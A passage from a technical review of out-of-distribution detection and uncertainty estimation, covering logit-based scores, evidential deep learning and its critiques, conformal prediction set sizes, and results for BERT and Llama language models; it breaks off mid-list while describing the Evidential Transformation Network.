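No logit-based score can separate inputs whose hidden features have collapsed together. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The hidden features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and even the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features, had an AUROC of only 0.537. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

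Features can also overlap between things that look nothing alike. Logit-based scores from ImageNet networks did about as well as chance on photographs of striped textures. The scores are also likely to fail on images that show a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one, since the familiar object still activates its features.

Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier's uncertainty about the label is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. As a best case, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from OOD ones using the model's hidden features. Even with the largest model they tested, its AUROC on a near-OOD set was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear detector might separate more of the images. Their argument implies that detection can't be guaranteed, but it can still be useful when the features of familiar and OOD images overlap little, as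 the far-OOD results on CIFAR networks show.

Changes in contrast and scale cause a different failure. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling every pixel value doubles every feature and every logit. In the ten-class example, this would lower u from 0.061 to 0.0005 for an OOD image with a norm of 5, giving it the same u as a strong familiar image. Halving the contrast of a familiar image would raise its u and could cause a false alarm. The effect is weaker in real networks because they have constants and pixel values have a maximum.

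Some kinds of noise also strengthen the features. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs weakened the features and moved the network's outputs towards the constant prediction. Impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, strengthened the features and moved the outputs away from that prediction. The network predicted higher ages for noisier images, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

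Training also gives some classes tight clusters with large feature norms, while others have smaller norms or are more spread out. Suppose a typical truck image has a norm of 10 and a typical deer image has a norm of 6. An OOD image that matches "truck" with a norm of 7 has a u of 0.009, and an ordinary deer has a u of 0.024. A single threshold that catches the OOD image also flags the deer, even though a norm of 7 is unusually low for a truck. *GHOST* reports that the detection of new classes varies widely between the known classes, and it standardizes the logits separately for each class to reduce the influence of feature norms. The class-specific thresholds of Guarrera and colleagues address the same problem.

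Finally, an attacker can search for inputs with strong features by using the slope of the log-sum-exp with respect to each pixel to decide which way to change that pixel. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If the slopes average 0.1 in absolute value, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the log-sum-exp by about 3. In the ten-class example, that would lower u from 0.345 to 0.024. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits in this way to cause errors, the features became stronger in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant prediction.

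An attacker can make a new class look familiar or a familiar class look new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies both kinds of attack on softmax confidence and on the maximum logit.

### Errors on familiar images

Finding the network's own mistakes is a separate task, and the feature norm can make a score worse at it. If the softmax probabilities are correct, the chance that a prediction is wrong is exactly 1 minus the softmax confidence, so no other score can rank the predictions better. In the ten-class example, the network would then be wrong about half the time on the input that half matches two classes, but only 3% of the time on the input that matches one class with a norm of 5. The Dempster-Shafer metric is nevertheless lower for the first input, at 0.032 compared with 0.061, which wrongly ranks it as less uncertain.

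In practice the probabilities are not exactly correct, so the question needs testing. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) compared scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers that could decline to answer when their confidence was low. They measured the error rate on accepted images as they varied the share accepted, and summarized it as a number that is 0 if the score ranks the images perfectly and 1 if it ranks them randomly. VGG16 is an older network, and EfficientNet-V2-XL is a more accurate one with unusually poor confidence scores.

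| Score | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Maximum logit | 0.338 | 0.768 |
| Margin between the two largest logits | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Maximum logit after normalization | 0.202 | 0.169 |

The plain maximum logit did much worse than softmax confidence on both networks, and it did not improve the result by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 networks. The Dempster-Shafer metric was not among the main scores compared. It usually ranks inputs much like the maximum logit, so it probably has the same weakness, though their rankings can differ more with 1,000 classes.

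The normalization in the last row subtracts the average logit and divides by the p-norm of what remains:

(max z − z̄) / (Σ_k |z_k − z̄|^p)^{1/p},

where z̄ is the average logit and p is a setting that Cattelan and Silva tune on labeled images. For logits (3, 1, 0) and p = 4, the result is 0.92. Doubling the logits or adding 10 to each of them leaves it unchanged. The method thus removes both the common level and the overall size of the logits, which are the very things that logit-based OOD scores try to keep.

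Normalization or a similar adjustment clearly helped 58 of the 84 networks, and fewer than 500 labeled images were enough for tuning. With softmax confidence, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate stayed above 2% no matter how many images it rejected. After normalization, it reached 2% while classifying 55.3% of the images.

The gains carried over to shifted data. Selecting images by softmax confidence let a ResNet-50 classify 52.3% of moderately corrupted images at its original accuracy of 80.8%, and selecting them by the normalized logit raised that share to 58.6%.

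For the other 26 networks, including VGG16, softmax confidence was about as good as any alternative. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with room for improvement tended to be underconfident, with too much probability spread over unlikely classes. They suspect this is caused by training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%.

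### Energy and the size of prediction sets

The energy score can still help on familiar data if it adjusts a softmax-based score and does not replace it. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, use it this way in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes instead of a single one. The set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The standard procedure has three steps:

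1. Define a nonconformity score S(x, y), which is high when label y seems implausible for input x.
2. Compute S for the correct labels of a separate calibration set, and find the value q that about 95% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply S(x, y) by

G(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(−βE(x))),

where E is the energy score and β is a positive constant. When the log-sum-exp is well above zero, G is almost equal to it. Multiplying the score by G has the same effect as replacing q with q/G(x), so an input with weak logits gets a looser threshold and a larger set. With β = 1, G equals −log(1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(z_k))), which is the negative logarithm of the Dempster-Shafer metric with 1 in place of K.

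Two CIFAR-100 images with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 illustrate the idea. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the correct class of the second 27th. The images' negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08, so the second image gets a threshold 2.3 times as high.

The table gives the average number of classes per set for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, without and with the energy factor. APS, RAPS and SAPS are three standard nonconformity scores based on softmax probabilities.

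| Required coverage | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17 → 3.16 | 3.13 → 3.13 | 2.87 → 2.87 |
| 95% | 6.91 → 6.49 | 8.17 → 6.18 | 7.47 → 5.94 |
| 99% | 25.79 → 22.90 | 30.88 → 23.63 | 29.80 → 22.90 |

The sets contained the correct class almost equally often with and without the factor. The factor did not change the average set size at 90% coverage, but it reduced it by 6% to 24% at 95% and 99% coverage. The energy score therefore adds information that these softmax-based scores do not use, mainly about the difficult images that determine the set size at high coverage.

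The coverage guarantee holds only for new inputs from the same source as the calibration data. In one example, an ImageNet classifier receives a brain scan, and the energy factor makes the prediction set much larger. The larger set is a useful warning, but none of its classes can be correct.

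## Does training a network to output evidence work better?

Cross-entropy training leaves the total evidence in the Dempster-Shafer metric undetermined. Evidential deep learning (EDL) fixes this defect by using a squared-error loss that depends on the total. But the total is still not a count of observations, and the loss has no term for inputs unlike the training data. At best, EDL is slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and the original design can do worse.

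### The loss on one training example

Sensoy and colleagues train the network to output the evidence e_k directly, through a final layer such as a ReLU. The Dirichlet parameters α_k = e_k + 1 add up to S, and u = K/S. The expected probability of class k is p̂_k = α_k/S. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The loss is the squared error between the label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, averaged over all possible draws. This average has an exact formula:

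Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1).

The first sum is the error of the expected probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as the total evidence grows.

Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. They set the correct class's parameter to 1 and compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting Dirichlet and the uniform one. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so the penalty is zero when the wrong classes have no evidence. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could push the network to output zero evidence for images it would later have learned to classify.

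A network might assign a photograph of a cat evidence of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The expected probabilities are then 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083. The error is 0.292 and the variance is 0.042, for a loss of 0.333. The penalty compares a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 4, 1) to the uniform one and equals 0.953. The table adds three other outputs for the same photograph.

| Evidence | u | Expected probability of "cat" | Squared-error loss | Penalty |
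|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.953 |
| (69, 39, 9) | 0.025 | 0.583 | 0.296 | 3.738 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0 |
| (60, 0, 0) | 0.048 | 0.968 | 0.002 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same expected probabilities, so cross-entropy would be 0.539 for both. The row with the larger total has a lower squared-error loss but a much higher penalty, because it has much more wrong-class evidence. The bottom two rows have no penalty, and the loss keeps falling as the evidence for "cat" grows. Training on this single photograph would therefore keep raising the evidence, past 6 and then past 60, even though the data contains no more cats than before.

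Sensoy and colleagues also considered two other losses. One is −log p̂_y for the correct class y, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the expected probabilities and so does not depend on the total once those probabilities are fixed. The other averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet. They chose the squared error because the alternatives gave excessively high beliefs and were less stable. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that this choice lowered accuracy on harder data. With ReLU evidence on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 31.5% with the squared error, 61.3% with −log p̂_y and 68.6% with the averaged cross-entropy.

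### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNets and compared EDL with a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. In one test they trained on MNIST digits and used notMNIST, a set of images of letters, as the OOD data. In another they trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and held out the other five as OOD data. EDL classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, and the plain network 99.4%. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, EDL reached 83%, the plain network 76% and the best methods 84%.

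For the OOD images, they plotted how the entropy of each method's class probabilities was distributed. EDL came closest to maximum entropy in both tests. But they reported no AUROC, and the plots cover only the OOD images, so a network that gave every image equal probabilities would have had a perfect curve. They also found that accuracy on familiar images rose towards 100% as they rejected more of the predictions with high u, which partly answers this objection. The comparison with other methods used entropy throughout, so it does not test u itself as an OOD score.

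They also altered the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy but still assigned high confidence to its wrong predictions. EDL's predictions had high entropy on the images it misclassified. This attack is designed to change the predicted label, so the experiment barely tests EDL against an attacker who searches for inputs with high evidence.

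### Can familiar data teach ignorance elsewhere?

The penalty removes evidence for "dog" from photographs of cats. But the loss is a sum over training examples, so if the training set has no birds, no term penalizes evidence on a photograph of a bird. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) describes high uncertainty far from the training data as an intentional design choice, promoted by the penalty, but the penalty does not guarantee it.

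The network may behave as intended on images that activate its features weakly, if the last layer's bias terms are small. Ordinary logit-based scores benefit from the same effect, so EDL should share their failures on unfamiliar inputs that activate its features strongly.

Far from the data, in the last linear region along a ray, the evidence for class k is max(0, tv_k + a_k), where t is the scaling factor, v_k is the slope and a_k is a constant. If any slope is positive, the total evidence grows without limit as t increases, and u tends to 0. If all the slopes are negative, the evidence eventually reaches zero, and u is then exactly 1.

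With slopes of (2, 1, −1) and constants of zero, the evidence is (2t, t, 0). Then u falls from 0.5 at t = 1 to 0.09 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 100. The expected probability of the top class tends to 2/3, whereas softmax confidence would tend to 1. So ReLU evidence can avoid certainty about the label, but u still approaches zero, though more slowly than with exponential evidence. Cross-entropy with weight decay forces the outputs to average zero, but the evidential loss does not, so all the slopes could be negative, although nothing in the loss makes them negative.

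### Zero evidence stops learning

Zero evidence is the right output for an input outside the network's classes, such as a bird, but the network can't learn from a training example that gets zero evidence. If every output is negative before the final ReLU, a small change to the weights leaves the evidence at zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero even though the example has the correct label. Pandey and Yu proved this and demonstrated it with four MNIST digits. An evidential LeNet without dropout learned two of them and then stopped at 50% accuracy, because the other two had fallen to zero evidence. An ordinary softmax network soon learned all four.

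Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of ReLU. Softplus and the exponential never reach zero, but their gradients shrink as the evidence does. The derivative of exp(z) is exp(z), so an output with 0.01 units of evidence passes on only 1% of the gradient.

Pandey and Yu's remedy uses exponential evidence and adds the term −u log e_y to the loss, where e_y is the evidence for the correct class. They treat u as a constant when computing the gradient, so the term's derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is −u. The term therefore pushes that logit up most strongly at zero evidence and more weakly as evidence accumulates. The table shows their results with the loss −log p̂_y.

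| Evidence function | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 41.4% ± 19.6% | 61.3% | 0.743 |
| Softplus | 95.2% | 74.5% | 0.806 |
| Exponential | 95.1% | 76.1% | 0.880 |
| Exponential with added term | 95.2% | 76.4% | 0.883 |

An ordinary network scored by softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.867. ReLU evidence was far worse, and the best evidential network was better by 0.016. Pandey and Yu did not compute the Dempster-Shafer metric or the energy score for the ordinary network. For the plain Wide ResNet in the extended SNGP paper, switching to the metric added 0.042 on the same pair of data sets without retraining. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves open whether evidential training works better than simply changing the score.

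The exponential alone does not prevent the problem when the penalty is strong. On CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full weight, 96.6% of the training images had an average evidence of at most 0.01. The added term reduced that share to 0.06%. Pandey and colleagues later extended the remedy to a wider family of evidence functions.

### Can class labels reward truthful uncertainty?

A better loss might make u an accurate measure of uncertainty as well as a trainable one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the usual losses cannot. If a network outputs a distribution over probabilities, they require that its uncertainty decrease, on average, as it is trained on more data, and that the distribution narrow to the true probabilities with unlimited data.

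Their main example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The argument has three premises:

- Each observation is heads or tails, never a probability.
- The training loss averages an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, as the squared-error loss above does.
- The ordinary loss is convex, so its average over a spread of probabilities is never lower than its value at their mean.

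The best prediction therefore puts all its weight on a single point, the observed frequency. That point is 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and also after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The network should express much more uncertainty about the probability of heads after only 10 tosses, but the loss is lowest when it expresses none in either case.

A penalty for departing from the uniform distribution prevents this collapse, but the amount of uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best prediction was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. The uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.97.

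The same simulation is weaker evidence that uncertainty fails to shrink. With λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. If the penalty applied to every toss, as the theory assumes, the entropy would level off. The reported values depend mostly on the number of tosses divided by λ, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole data set, as ordinary Bayesian updating does.

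Shen and colleagues also found errors in the proofs of the two theorems about penalized losses. The proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to be 0, but in the continuous case it is minus infinity. The errors don't affect the theorem about losses without a penalty.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the argument from particular losses to losses in general. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which means that only reporting the true probabilities minimizes it on average. They ask whether any loss has this property for a distribution over probabilities.

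Someone could believe that a coin is certainly fair, or that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both beliefs give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss, so any given report has the same expected loss under both. No loss on a single toss can therefore make each belief the unique best report when it is true. Repeated tosses of the same coin would distinguish the beliefs, but a training photograph usually has only one label.

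Their theorem claims too much, because it also rules out losses for which the true belief is one of several best reports. With two classes, the squared error of the expected probability meets the theorem's first set of conditions, yet the true belief minimizes it, as does every other belief with the same mean. The coin example supports the narrower claim that labels alone cannot single out the true belief. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a prior, which then influences the answer.

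### Comparing the output with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing an evidential network with many ordinary networks, each trained on a different training set of the same size from the same source. The spread of the ordinary networks' predictions for a given input shows how much the answer depends on the particular training data. The evidential network should report a similar spread.

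In their simulation, the input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh data and compared them with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without a penalty on certainty, the loss averaged over the predicted distribution produced almost no reported uncertainty, and the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the penalty, the reported spread was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not help much.

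When the loss depends only on the expected probability, as −log p̂_y does, many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well. With such a loss, different training runs on the same data gave very different uncertainties.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget". It fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples at a level that depends on λ, whatever the true level is. A defender of the penalty could reject their standard, which they do not present as the one true measure because it depends on the architecture and the training method. But even if the network's uncertainty matched some other standard well, the defender would still have to explain why λ has the right value.

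### Uncertainty that does not shrink with more data

Shen and colleagues derive exactly what a common group of evidential losses teaches. These losses average the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet and add λ times the KL divergence of the whole Dirichlet from the uniform one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal parameters are

α_k = 1 + p(k|x)/λ,

where p(k|x) is the true probability of class k for input x. The number of training examples does not appear.

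With three classes and λ = 0.01, a clear photograph of a cat should get the parameters (101, 1, 1). A photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog should get (51, 51, 1). The sum is 103 in both cases, so u is 0.029 for every familiar input, however many training examples there were. Halving λ would roughly halve u. In experiments on real images, accuracy rose with the size of the training set, but the networks' epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

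The formula does not exactly match the original EDL loss. Shen and colleagues write its penalty as covering the whole Dirichlet, but Sensoy and colleagues leave out the correct class. The evidence is not a count in either version, and in Sensoy and colleagues' version a clearly labeled photograph has no finite target, as the last two rows of the loss table illustrate.

OOD detection can work with a fixed total for familiar inputs, as long as unfamiliar inputs get a lower one. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and found that smaller values gave better detection. This is hard to explain if u measures real ignorance, but it makes sense for an energy-based detector, because a smaller λ raises the target for familiar images and leaves more room for unfamiliar ones to score below it.

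### Replies and repairs

The main defense of EDL is that its numbers can be useful without being exact. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only a correct ranking, which probably explains why EDL often works well there. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies EDL to users' clicks, acknowledges that its training does not in theory converge to the right distribution. It treats the result as a useful heuristic and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse to a single point. This is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but the reported uncertainty then depends on when training stops.

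Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single network, which cannot show how predictions would vary with the training data. They instead train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, a step called distillation. The resulting uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. The method was among the best at both OOD detection and finding errors, and it clearly beat ordinary evidential methods on CIFAR-100. Training takes several times as much computation, but a prediction still takes only one pass through one network.

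Distillation also avoids the limits of class labels, because the evidential network learns from probability vectors. In the coin example, it would be trained on either many predictions near 1/2 or a mixture of predictions near 0 and 1, and a different distribution fits each case. The evidential network is only as good as the networks it copies, so if their predictions for a bird all agree, it will learn to be certain too.

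*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that methods like EDL lack a principled foundation, and derives a new training objective from possibility theory, a different formal account of incomplete knowledge. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the evidential approach but replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution, which can express more kinds of belief but does not add information to the labels.

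### Training with outliers

The most direct way to teach a network to output low evidence on unfamiliar inputs is to include some in training. Malinin and Gales's Prior Networks do this with two targets. For a familiar image, the target is a Dirichlet with a large parameter for the correct class, typically 100 to 1,000 above the others. For an outlier, the target is the uniform Dirichlet, where S = K and u = 1.

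The original version handled ambiguous images badly. If half the labels for a kind of image are "cat" and half are "dog", the target of its loss is a mixture of two sharp distributions, one at each class. A single Dirichlet can only cover both by spreading out, which looks like ignorance. A 2019 version reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which makes the target a sharp distribution around equal probabilities for "cat" and "dog". This correctly represents confidence that the image is ambiguous.

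Energy fine-tuning, which the PreLoad experiments included, applies the same idea to ordinary logits. It adds the following terms to the cross-entropy loss, with a weight that the user chooses:

- max(0, E − m_in)² for familiar images
- max(0, m_out − E)² for outliers

Here E is the energy score, and m_in and m_out are the two margins. At margins of −log 100 and −log 3, the exponentials of the logits sum to 100 and 3, which with three classes gives Dempster-Shafer values of 0.029 and 0.5. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss determines the common level of the logits, at least for the training images.

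Shen and colleagues point out that the two methods are nearly the same, since both set one total for familiar images and a lower one for outliers. Both rely on the user to decide which images count as unfamiliar instead of inferring ignorance from labels, so the coin argument does not rule them out.

How well training on outliers transfers to other inputs has to be tested. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR images, the 2019 Prior Network showed no clear advantage over a similar method trained without outliers, and its performance depended heavily on the architecture. In the PreLoad experiments, training an ordinary extra class on outliers greatly improved detection on the usual OOD sets, but neither that class nor energy fine-tuning reliably prevented saturation far from the data.

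## Do these scores work for transformers and language models?

The saturation result does not apply to transformers because they normalize the features before the last layer, which bounds the logits. Normalization also removes much of the difference in feature length that helps the Dempster-Shafer metric u recognize unfamiliar images. Researchers have reported gains from distance-aware layers and from treating logits as evidence in experiments with the language models BERT and Llama. However, none of these experiments compares u with softmax confidence on the same unmodified network.

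### What normalization changes

The proof by Hein and colleagues requires piecewise linear logits and an input that can grow without limit. Transformers break the first condition because their activation functions are usually smooth, such as GELU, their attention layers multiply features by each other, and their normalization layers divide features by their overall size. Normalization prevents saturation, but smooth activations alone would not, since GELU is almost identical to ReLU for large inputs.

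Llama models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If r is the vector of d features from the last block, the output layer receives

h_i = g_i r_i / √(ε + (1/d) Σ_j r_j²),

where the g_i are trainable gains and ε is a tiny constant. Without the gains, the squares of the h_i would add up to at most d, so h would have a length of at most √d however long r is. The gains can be absorbed into the output weights by setting v_ki = g_i w_ki. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

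|z_k| ≤ √d ‖v_k‖.

Let B be the largest of these bounds over the K classes. The exponentials of the logits add up to at most K exp(B), so

u ≥ 1 / (1 + exp(B)).

Softmax confidence is likewise at most 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−2B)), so neither score can indicate complete certainty. This guarantee is weak in practice, because with 4,096 features, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and ‖v_k‖ = 1, B is 64 and the bound allows u to fall to about 2 × 10^−28.

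The second condition fails for text because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up. An image can be scaled up by multiplying its pixel values, but in a vision transformer that normalizes the input to every block, the logits approach fixed values as the scale increases.

Normalization loses the information in the length of r. In the earlier ten-class example, features that match one class gave a u of 0.0005 at a norm of 10 and 0.345 at a norm of 2.5. If a normalization layer rescales both vectors to a length of 10, u is 0.0005 for both. Direction still affects u, so features that match the class only half as well keep their u of 0.061. But normalization also removes one cause of failure, because doubling all the features no longer makes an unfamiliar image look familiar.

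Direction can contain enough information for a logit-based score to work. For example, when Müller and Hein tested a vision transformer, the energy score detected OOD images better than softmax confidence did.

### Detecting out-of-scope requests with BERT

CLINC is a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. It covers 150 kinds of request, called intents, with 150 training sentences each, and includes 1,500 requests that fit none of them. The assistant should decline these out-of-scope requests instead of starting the wrong service.

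*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* gives results, averaged over ten runs, for BERT classifiers trained only on the 150 intents.

| Network | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.938 | 0.799 |
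| Ensemble of plain networks | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.973 | 0.910 |

Spectral normalization matters more here than it did on CIFAR. Adding it to the Gaussian process layer raises the AUROC by 0.028, even though the researchers applied it to only one layer near the output. They did not normalize the rest of BERT because its pre-training already preserves distances well. SNGP's AUROC is 0.005 higher than that of the ensemble of plain networks, which is only about one standard error if the published spreads of 0.01 are standard deviations. But SNGP takes 17 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 84 for the ensemble.

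It is unclear which uncertainty score produced these numbers. The original 2020 version specifies the Dempster-Shafer metric for its CIFAR tests but no score for CLINC. According to the 2022 version, its main results use softmax confidence, yet its CLINC figures for single networks are identical to those from 2020. Either both versions used softmax confidence on CLINC, or the 2022 description does not apply to CLINC. The results therefore support distance-aware layers for text, but they do not show whether u beats softmax confidence.

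Training length may explain part of the gain. SNGP trained for 40 passes through the data, compared with 150 in the original BERT recipe, and a plain network that followed that recipe could have become more overconfident. The 2020 experiments also normalized BERT's features before the Gaussian process layer, so "distance" there mainly means a difference in direction.

### When several next words are right

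A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3.1). At each step it assigns a logit to every token and picks the next one from the resulting probabilities. Unlike "cat" and "dog", these classes are not mutually exclusive, because a sentence can often continue in several correct ways.

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which softmax confidence is lower for the easier of two questions. When asked to name a US president, LLaMA-2 gave its most likely name a probability of only 0.377, because many names are correct. When asked about the future of the universe, it gave a high probability to a single hypothesis.

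The Dempster-Shafer metric, u, handles such ties differently. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one suitable token has a logit of 15, and all the others have logits of 0. Softmax confidence is 0.97 and u is 0.029. If a second suitable token also has a logit of 15, softmax confidence drops to 0.49, but u also drops, to 0.015, which means less uncertainty. This is a weakness when a tie signals a likely misclassification, but it makes sense when both tokens are suitable.

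A large vocabulary causes a different problem. If the 99,998 unsuitable tokens had logits of 3 instead of 0, together they would contribute 2 million units of evidence, compared with 3.3 million for each suitable token. The metric would then depend heavily on tokens that the model would almost never choose.

### LogTokU

Ma and colleagues' method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), avoids this problem by using only the M largest logits. It treats each of these logits as a parameter α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, without exponentiating it. With A as the sum of the α_k, it computes two kinds of uncertainty:

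- Aleatoric: AU = −Σ_k (α_k/A) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(A + 1))
- Epistemic: EU = M / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. AU is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. EU has the same form as the Dempster-Shafer metric, with the logit itself as the evidence. It simplifies to 1/(1 + m), where m is the average of the M largest logits, so EU ranks tokens as that average does. With M = 1, EU is equivalent to the maximum logit.

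Ma and colleagues interpret the four combinations as follows:

- **High AU, high EU:** the model lacks the relevant knowledge.
- **Low AU, high EU:** one token stands out, but with little evidence behind it.
- **Low AU, low EU:** the model is sure of one token, such as the next word of a fixed phrase.
- **High AU, low EU:** several tokens are suitable, as when a comma could be replaced by many other words.

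The table shows the two measures for M = 2.

| Two largest logits | Softmax confidence (two tokens) | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.500 |
| (20, 18) | 0.88 | 0.679 | 0.050 |
| (30, 28) | 0.88 | 0.684 | 0.033 |
| (20, 2) | 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.083 |

The first three rows differ only by a constant added to both logits. This changes EU, as intended, but also raises AU from 0 to almost its maximum of 0.693. AU therefore does not measure only how ambiguous the next word is.

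The method requires the common level of the logits to be meaningful, and cross-entropy alone does not make it so. Ma and colleagues argue that it does. They rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus other terms, and conclude that training penalizes shifts in the logits. The rewriting is correct, but the other terms cancel the penalty. For logits of (3, 1, 0), adding 10 to every logit raises the evidential term from 0.56 to 0.97 and lowers the other terms by the same amount. The total loss stays at 0.17, and its gradient with respect to the logits is also unchanged. Any meaning in the common level must come from other parts of training, such as the optimizer, weight decay or normalization.

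LogTokU could still work in practice, and Ma and colleagues tested it on six Llama models from 2023 and 2024. In the first test, the models labeled emotions in tweets from the SemEval benchmark, where several labels can be correct. Each model gave one label and could add a second, which earned a point if correct and could cost a point if wrong. The baselines always gave one label, always gave two, or used the largest probability or the entropy to decide whether to add the second. Using EU for this decision scored 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than the best baseline.

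Stronger baselines than these are possible. One of them adds a second label when the largest probability is high, even though that leaves little probability for any other label. A more natural rule would use the second label's own probability, but Ma and colleagues do not include such a rule.

The second test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Each response counted as correct or incorrect based on an automatic measure of its similarity to reference answers. LogTokU computes each token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and scores the response by averaging the reliability of its least reliable tokens. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect responses for three of the six models.

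| Method | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B | LLaMA3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.614 | 0.684 | 0.612 |
| Token entropy | 0.643 | 0.725 | 0.640 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.492 | 0.537 | 0.629 |
| LogTokU | 0.718 | 0.798 | 0.697 |

Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. It does poorly here, possibly because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it consistently. LogTokU beat the best baseline, token entropy, on all six models, by 0.024 to 0.075. This suggests that the size of the logits is informative in language models. But the comparison includes neither the maximum logit nor the energy score, so it does not show whether the Dirichlet formulas improve on simpler logit-based scores.

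### Learning how much evidence the logits contain

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, start from the opposite premise. They prove that cross-entropy can approach zero while the total evidence either stays finite or grows without limit. Their remedy is to learn how to rescale the logits for each input, without changing the pretrained model. The Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) works in three steps:

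1. A small network takes the model's last hidden features and outputs a gamma distribution over a positive scaling factor a.
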